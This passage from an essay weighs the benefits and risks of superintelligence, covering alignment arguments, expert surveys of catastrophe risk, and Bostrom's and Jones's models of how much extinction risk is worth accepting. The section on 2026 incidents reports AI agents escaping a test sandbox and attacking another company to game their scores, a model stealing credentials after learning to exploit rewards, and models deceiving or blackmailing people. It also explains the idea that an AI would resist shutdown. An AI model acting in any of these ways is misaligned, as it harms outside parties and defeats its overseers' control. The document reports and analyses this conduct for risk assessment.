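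The lawyers balance each other because each can answer the other's arguments, but many dangerous abilities don't balance this way. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that an engineered pathogen could kill most people on Earth after a single release, and that swarms of drones are currently much cheaper to build than to defend against. If a billion people had an AI that could help them make such a pathogen, and only one in a hundred million wanted to, ten people would try. Giving everyone else the same AI might help them develop vaccines, but the attackers would have a head start.

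Zuckerberg accepts part of this. He thinks full access is the best long-term protection in cybersecurity, where open-source software has a good record, but he wants governments and other institutions to coordinate on biological risks. A year earlier, he had said that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released openly (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*). So even under his proposal, somebody would still have to decide what to withhold.

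People could also use a superintelligence without controlling it. Digital Trends' *Mark Zuckerberg wants AI superintelligence in everyone's hands* points out that Meta's users would have no control over its infrastructure, safeguards or limits. Equal access to a model would not mean equal power either, since a rich litigant could run a thousand copies of an AI lawyer for a month while a poor one ran a single copy for an hour. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, warned in a 2024 blog post quoted by Fast Company that without enough chips and energy, AI would become "mostly a tool for rich people". The trial of an AI adviser for Kenyan small businesses found no average benefit, so it gives little support to Zuckerberg's forecast about jobs.

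Some proposals try to avoid both dangers. Drago and Laine want to spread AI widely and also protect the world against AI catastrophes, including engineered pandemics, partly because fear of such catastrophes is a common argument for putting AI under central control. Davidson and his co-authors would share the most dangerous capabilities among several institutions that can check one another, such as a legislature, the courts and independent auditors, but not with the general public. This would make both a coup and a home-made plague less likely. It would do less for incomes, because most people would still rent their AI from a company that could raise the price or cut them off.

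## The risk of losing control, and how much of it the benefits could justify

Every benefit that optimists expect from superintelligence depends on aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably pursues the ends its designers or users intend. An AI that can design a cure for Alzheimer's disease can probably design a pathogen too. If nobody can align superintelligence, there may be no gains for anyone, even a dictator who wanted them all for himself, because he would also need machines that obeyed him.

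A slightly misaligned AI might still do people a lot of good. People find today's chatbots useful even though they sometimes flatter users or make things up. But users can ignore a bad answer or close the program. The more an AI can do for people, the harder it would be to stop if its aims turned out to be wrong, so the danger grows along with the benefits.

### Why alignment might fail

A modern AI system's goals come from training, not from programmers writing them down. Programmers train a neural network, a huge collection of adjustable numbers, by repeatedly nudging the numbers to make the network's outputs score better. Different goals can lead to the same score, just as an employee who cares about customers and one who only wants a bonus may behave identically while the boss is watching. Researchers can't yet examine a network and reliably tell which goals it has learned.

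Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think this would be fatal in a superintelligence. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), they argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that AI won't stop at human level, that the goals developers specify in training won't be the ones that matter once a system can rewrite itself, and that nobody can inspect the plans of a network that engineers have grown rather than designed. The argument also relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI with almost any goal has reason to gather resources and prevent people from switching it off, because both would help it reach the goal. People would then be in its way even if it had nothing against them. Yudkowsky and Soares want an indefinite worldwide ban on advanced AI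 and on research into better algorithms.

The hardest part of this argument to establish is that everyone would die. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a catastrophe could kill billions of people and destroy civilization without causing extinction, so the argument also needs a mechanism that would kill the last survivors. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a superintelligence with its own uses for the whole planet would leave people nowhere to survive. That is plausible if the superintelligence is as powerful as they expect, but much less so if it is only somewhat more capable than people.

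Others think alignment is a hard engineering problem that researchers can solve. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued in 2023 that AI is in some ways easier to control than people are, because developers can read and change every number in a network and repeat an experiment as often as they like. Amodei takes misalignment seriously but distrusts predictions of doom based on first principles. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, quotes him as saying that people who don't build AI systems every day badly underestimate how often "clean-sounding stories" turn out to be wrong. Häggström replies that if Amodei's experience gives him reasons to expect a better outcome, he should explain them.

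Häggström is right that a poor record for theory in general doesn't show which way this theory is wrong. But Yudkowsky and Soares are reasoning about systems that nobody has built, while Amodei's experience is with systems that couldn't overpower humanity. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, takes a position between them. According to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*, he considers the risk from today's models low, but says researchers don't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and aren't clearly on track to find one.

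### Agents that went too far in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a large group of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The agents escaped their isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, which investigated at OpenAI's invitation, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the test calculated their scores so that they could outwit it.

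Anthropic saw something similar in a controlled experiment. Its researchers had trained a model in a setting where it could exploit flaws in how they rewarded it. During a later cybersecurity test, the model broke out of a simulated enclosure, stole credentials and attacked infrastructure in pursuit of its task. In other simulations, models have deceived or blackmailed people.

OpenAI's agents broke into another company to get a good score, and none of this suggests that they were trying to harm anyone. The theory predicts this kind of failure, since an AI can do great damage while pursuing a goal that has nothing to do with damage. The incident also shows that many agents can cooperate on something that none of their developers asked for.

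Optimists can reasonably point out that investigators were able to reconstruct what happened, and that developers learn most from failures small enough to survive. But learning from small failures may stop working as AI improves. Häggström cites growing evidence that current models can sometimes tell when they are being tested. A more capable system might behave well only until it no longer had to, in which case a clean test record would be poor evidence of safety.

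### How likely researchers think a catastrophe is

AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, published its fourth survey in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median respondent put the chance of the worst outcomes at 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023. The mean was higher, at about 18 per cent, because a minority gave much higher figures. About a quarter of respondents said 25 per cent or more.

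The question asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", as quoted in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). Someone who expected people to live on comfortably under permanent machine rule could therefore have given a high number.

The survey has other weaknesses. Researchers answered in December 2024, long before the incidents of 2026. AI Impacts wrote to nearly 20,000 addresses and got replies from about a tenth. People who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply. Employees of the leading companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less in the journals and conferences that AI Impacts drew its list from.

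The answers to another question show how much wording can matter. The same researchers gave 2042 as the year by which machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 when asked about automating every occupation.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives lower figures for a different event. In May and June 2026 the institute asked a panel of experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10 per cent of the world's population within a five-year period. If AI progress is slow up to 2030, the median expert puts the chance of this by 2100 at 2 per cent. If progress is rapid, so that AI matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work, the figure is 10 per cent. The second figure is more relevant to superintelligence. These experts seem less worried than the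 AI Impacts respondents, since they gave lower figures even though a catastrophe could meet their definition while falling far short of extinction. However, the AI Impacts respondents were also counting disempowerment.

People inside the companies often give higher figures. Hubinger personally puts the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10 per cent. He gave this estimate in September 2026 in support of Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of recklessly racing to build systems they can't control (Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026). According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50 per cent, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 per cent within three years without regulation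 or a coordinated slowdown. Such people know the technology well, but those who speak out are likely to be the most worried, and many chose to work on safety because they were already worried.

Geoffrey Hinton also thinks 10 per cent within a decade is not unreasonable, but adds that "Nobody knows how to estimate it". That figure has become something of a convention. When researchers put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models, the median answer was 10 per cent, probably because the models had learned from published surveys.

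### Bostrom's case for taking the risk

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks how much of this risk would be worth taking for the sake of people alive today. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation, because people will still die, mostly of age-related disease, if they don't build superintelligence. He rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette because a player who declines to pull the trigger stays safe.

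In his simplest model, people either launch superintelligence immediately or never launch it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, since global life expectancy is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30. With it, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That is about 0.07 per cent a year, so people would live another 1/0.0007 years on average, or roughly 1,400. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

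(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the 1,400 would become 60 and the limit would fall to 33 per cent. The result therefore depends heavily on how far medicine can slow ageing, which is very uncertain.

The general version also allows for changes in the quality of life. Let *m*₀ and *m*₁ be the yearly risk of death before and after a successful launch, and let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be how good a year of life is before and after. Launching then raises quality-adjusted life expectancy if

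*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀)

For example, if superintelligence added only 20 years but also made life twice as good, the limit would be 67 per cent instead of 33.

The choice between now and never is artificial, because people could also wait while researchers make AI safer. Bostrom therefore lets the risk fall by a constant percentage each year. Waiting an extra year reduces the danger of the launch, but some people die in the meantime who would otherwise have lived to benefit. If *r* is the rate at which the risk falls, it is best to launch once the risk is down to

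(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*)

The table applies his formula to a starting risk of 50 per cent.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk at which to launch | Best time to wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none |
| 5% | 32% | 8.8 years |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years |

A long wait is justified only when safety research progresses at a moderate speed. If progress is very slow, waiting achieves too little to be worth the deaths that occur in the meantime, and if it is very fast, the work is soon done. Even at a moderate speed, the best policy involves a risk that most people would find shocking. At a 5 per cent yearly improvement in safety, Bostrom's imaginary planner would launch with a 32 per cent chance of killing everyone.

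Bostrom then relaxes some of the assumptions. Many people care less about the distant future, which makes centuries of extra life less valuable relative to the next few decades. If each year counts for 3 per cent less than the one before, the 97 per cent limit in the simplest model falls to about 44 per cent. In the table's 10 per cent case, the best wait increases from 9.4 years to about 11.3. However, if life after the launch is much better than life now, caring less about the future can make an earlier launch preferable. Extra years may also have diminishing marginal utility. Few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, although it leaves their expected remaining life unchanged. Allowing for this makes the best wait longer, but not drastically.

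Bostrom also doubts that safety would improve at a constant rate. Until AGI exists, researchers have to practise on weaker systems. Once it exists, they can study it directly and use it to help with the work. He therefore expects a burst of rapid progress over the first weeks or months, fairly fast progress for perhaps another year, and diminishing returns after that. Because waiting is most valuable during the burst, he favours moving quickly to AGI and then pausing for a few months or years before deploying it fully, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He thinks the length of the pause should depend on the results of safety tests, though he assumes that the tests would be better at spotting a terrible system than at telling a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one.

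He stresses that none of this is a policy recommendation. A pause might come too early, so that people lose patience before it would help most. It could also push research into the military or to less careful countries, or become a permanent ban. He prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses up its own lead, since that needs no new authority and ends by itself when a rival catches up. That lead is currently only a few months.

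### If only some people get the extra years

Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor, who have less to lose, would gain the most from an early launch. But his calculations assume that everyone gets the treatment, and he leaves wider questions of distribution outside the scope of his paper.

Those questions can reverse the result for most people. Suppose that a successful launch gives one person in ten 1,400 years of remaining life, while the other nine still have the 40 years they would have had without it. The average is 0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 40 = 176 years, so launching raises average life expectancy as long as the risk is below 1 − 40/176, or about 77 per cent. But the nine gain nothing if the launch succeeds and lose all 40 years if it fails, so any risk shortens their life expectancy. At a 50 per cent risk, the average rises from 40 years to 88, but life expectancy for nine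 people in ten falls from 40 years to 20.

If nobody knew who would be in the lucky tenth, each person would have the same expectation of 176 years, and everyone could have a selfish reason to accept a large risk. In practice, people would have a fairly good idea, because a shareholder in California would have much better prospects than a farmer in Malawi.

In Bostrom's model, poor people would lose far less by getting treatment late than by never getting it. HIV drugs took about twenty years to reach half of the people who needed them. If a cure for ageing took twenty years to reach someone, that person would have a 61 per cent chance of living to receive it, assuming a constant death rate as Bostrom does. Their expected remaining life would be about 865 years, and the limit on acceptable risk would fall only from 97 to 95 per cent.

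The nine who never got it might still gain from cheap goods and better ordinary medicine. If these made their lives a tenth better without making them longer, a risk of up to about 9 per cent would be worth accepting for them. That is slightly below the median estimate in the AI Impacts survey.

### Jones's trade-off between growth and extinction

The economist Charles Jones is cautious about explosive growth because of his work on weak links. In *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024), he assumes for the sake of argument that AI brings such growth, and asks what chance of extinction would be worth accepting in return. The answer depends on how fast marginal utility, the value of an extra dollar, falls as people get richer. Jones measures this with a number, γ, where doubling someone's consumption divides their marginal utility by 2^γ. A γ of 1 gives the logarithmic formula for wellbeing, and a γ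 of 2 gives the more sharply curved one, 1 − 1/*c*.

Jones compares a world with 2 per cent growth and no AI to one in which AI raises growth to 10 per cent, or makes consumption infinite immediately. He also considers what happens if AI halves the death rate, which would raise life expectancy in his model from 100 to 200 years. The 2023 working-paper version, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), gives these limits on the acceptable risk of extinction:

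| | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 10% growth, death rate halved | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Infinite consumption, death rate halved | 95% | 30% | 27% |

Infinite wealth can add surprisingly little to the value of life. Jones estimates that a year of life in the United States is worth about six times what a person consumes in a year. When γ is 2, this makes a year of life today worth 6 units and a year with unlimited goods worth 7. If the move from 6 to 7 were immediate and permanent, it would justify a risk of up to one in seven. But ordinary growth would eventually bring people close to 7 anyway. On Jones's assumptions, that growth accounts for half of the gain, so the highest justifiable risk falls to one in fourteen, or 7.1 per cent.

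When γ is 2 or 3, halving the death rate greatly raises the limit on acceptable extinction risk because lower mortality and extinction risk are, as Jones puts it, "in the same units". The ceiling on how much goods can add to well-being therefore doesn't apply.

The logarithmic case is very sensitive to the size of the danger. In a simpler model, Jones supposes that AI raises growth to 10 per cent but carries a chance of extinction each year people use it. If that chance is 1 per cent, it is best to use the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times as rich and carries a one in three chance of killing everyone. If it is 2 per cent, it is best not to use the AI at all. When γ is 2 and the yearly risk is 1 per cent, it is best to stop after four and a half years.

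For both Jones and Bostrom, most of the case for taking a large risk comes from longer lives. Bostrom accepts a much higher risk largely because he multiplies remaining life expectancy by 35, while Jones doubles it. If AI brought wealth but not longevity, and γ were 2 or more, no gamble in Jones's table would be worth a 10 per cent risk. But the value of γ is disputed, and the data on American incomes and happiness seem to fit logarithmic utility (γ = 1) better. Jones finds the implications of logarithmic utility unappealing, because it would justify any risk short of certain extinction if the reward were infinite consumption.

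### The cost of a year's delay

Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day. That is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75 per cent of a world population of 8.2 billion. If superintelligence would prevent all these deaths, delaying it by a year would lead to as many deaths, on average, as adding 0.75 percentage points to the risk of extinction. By this measure, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by more than that, for example from 10 per cent to 9.

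The count makes several assumptions:

- Superintelligence would eventually prevent every death. If it prevented only half, the break-even point would fall to about 0.38 points. A slow start makes less difference, because a delay of a year pushes back the whole schedule by a year.
- Every death is equally bad. Most of those who die in a given year are old, while extinction would kill children too. This matters less if everyone who survived could expect another 1,400 years.
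- Without superintelligence, medicine would not have saved these people.
- Only the people alive today matter.
- The delay has no other effects, such as more poverty in the meantime, or a war over who breaks the agreement.

The count also shows that Bostrom's timing model exaggerates how many people a short delay would kill. To get an average of 40 remaining years from a constant risk of death, he has to assume that 2.5 per cent of people die each year. The real figure is less than a third of that, because most people are too young to be likely to die soon. If safety improves by 10 per cent a year, putting 0.75 per cent into his formula lowers the risk at which to launch from 19 per cent to about 6 per cent. The death rate among people alive today would rise as they aged, so the best figure for a launch some years from now would be higher than 6 per cent. But for the next few years, Bostrom's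 reasoning supports waiting longer than his tables suggest.

### Objections to the calculation

Häggström objects most strongly to the restriction to people alive now. Bostrom's earlier work helped convince many people that future generations matter enormously, and in 2003 he argued that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they reduced the risk of extinction. Häggström thinks the new paper lets Bostrom argue for speed and then, if anyone complains, say he was only exploring one perspective.

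Bostrom has replied to similar complaints in online discussions of the paper. He says he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but thinks it may be part of a more complicated ethics whose parts are useful to study separately. He adds that voters and governments are closer to caring only about existing citizens than to caring equally about everyone who might ever live. This is true, but a government can care much less about future people and still care whether there are any. Even if the loss of all future generations counts only as much as the deaths of everyone alive, extinction is twice as bad as the simple count assumes, and a year's delay has to reduce the risk by only about 0.38 points to be worthwhile.

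In Jones's model, greater concern for the future can justify taking more risk, contrary to the usual view. With infinite consumption and γ at 2, discounting the future much less lowers his limit from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if AI doesn't affect mortality. But if AI halves the death rate, it raises the limit from 30 to 91 per cent, because all the later generations would live longer too. This rise assumes that nobody would find a safer way of extending life during an almost endless future, which is hard to believe.

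Häggström also objects to the lack of consent. A surgeon normally needs the patient's permission, but a few companies could launch superintelligence without asking anyone. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, so he proposes requiring it from a solid majority of the world's population. He doubts that many people would risk death in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000, and he thinks it is paternalistic to say that they have misunderstood their own interests. Bostrom's paper does not answer this objection. A consent requirement would also help spread the benefits, since people who expected none of the extra years would have little reason to vote for the risk unless someone guaranteed them a share.

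One forum critic compared the 97 per cent limit with an offer to give 3 per cent of people 1,400 years each by killing the other 97 per cent. Average life expectancy would be the same as in Bostrom's gamble, yet almost everyone would call the offer monstrous. The gamble is arguably worse, since it would probably leave nobody to rebuild. Bostrom answered that his simple model was meant to show only when life expectancy rises, not that such a risk is acceptable. He added that actively killing people may differ morally from allowing a technology to develop, even if the same number of people would be expected to die. Both replies are reasonable, but in the first he concedes that higher life expectancy is not enough to justify a launch.

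Other critics pointed to outcomes the model leaves out. Death is the worst outcome in the model, but a badly aligned AI, or a cruel person controlling an obedient one, might keep people alive in misery. The model also gives little weight to the possibility that ordinary medical research could slow ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that such a breakthrough would make a longer wait worthwhile, but he doesn't estimate how likely it is.

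### Amodei's call to slow down

On 12 September 2026, days after Coxon's resignation, Amodei called for AI companies to slow development in an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier". This was a change of emphasis from *The Adolescence of Technology*, which came out earlier in the year and ended with the words "We have no time to lose". Häggström had criticized Amodei for insisting that companies had to keep pushing forward. According to the news agency ANI, Amodei now proposed outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators without waiting for others.

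Sam Altman agreed with him. Irving told Reuters that the proposal didn't go far enough, SMARTmania reports. He thinks the companies exaggerate the coordination problem, since any of them could simply stop. A company that stopped alone would let its rivals overtake it, which might not make the world much safer if they were less careful, but the company could certainly stop adding to the danger itself.

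Many experts outside the companies also seem to want more caution. More than half of the AI researchers in a recent survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). Most of the national security experts surveyed in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) thought the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe had reached or passed what they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI.

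Bostrom would prefer to save a pause until AGI exists, so when he would want one depends on when AGI arrives. The AI Impacts respondents' median date for machines that can do every task is 2042. If AGI arrives then, a slowdown in 2026 would come during the stage he would hurry through. But Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that internal results had made him more confident that progress could continue at its current pace into recursive self-improvement, the process behind an intelligence explosion. If he is right, the stage at which Bostrom thinks a pause would do the most good may be close.
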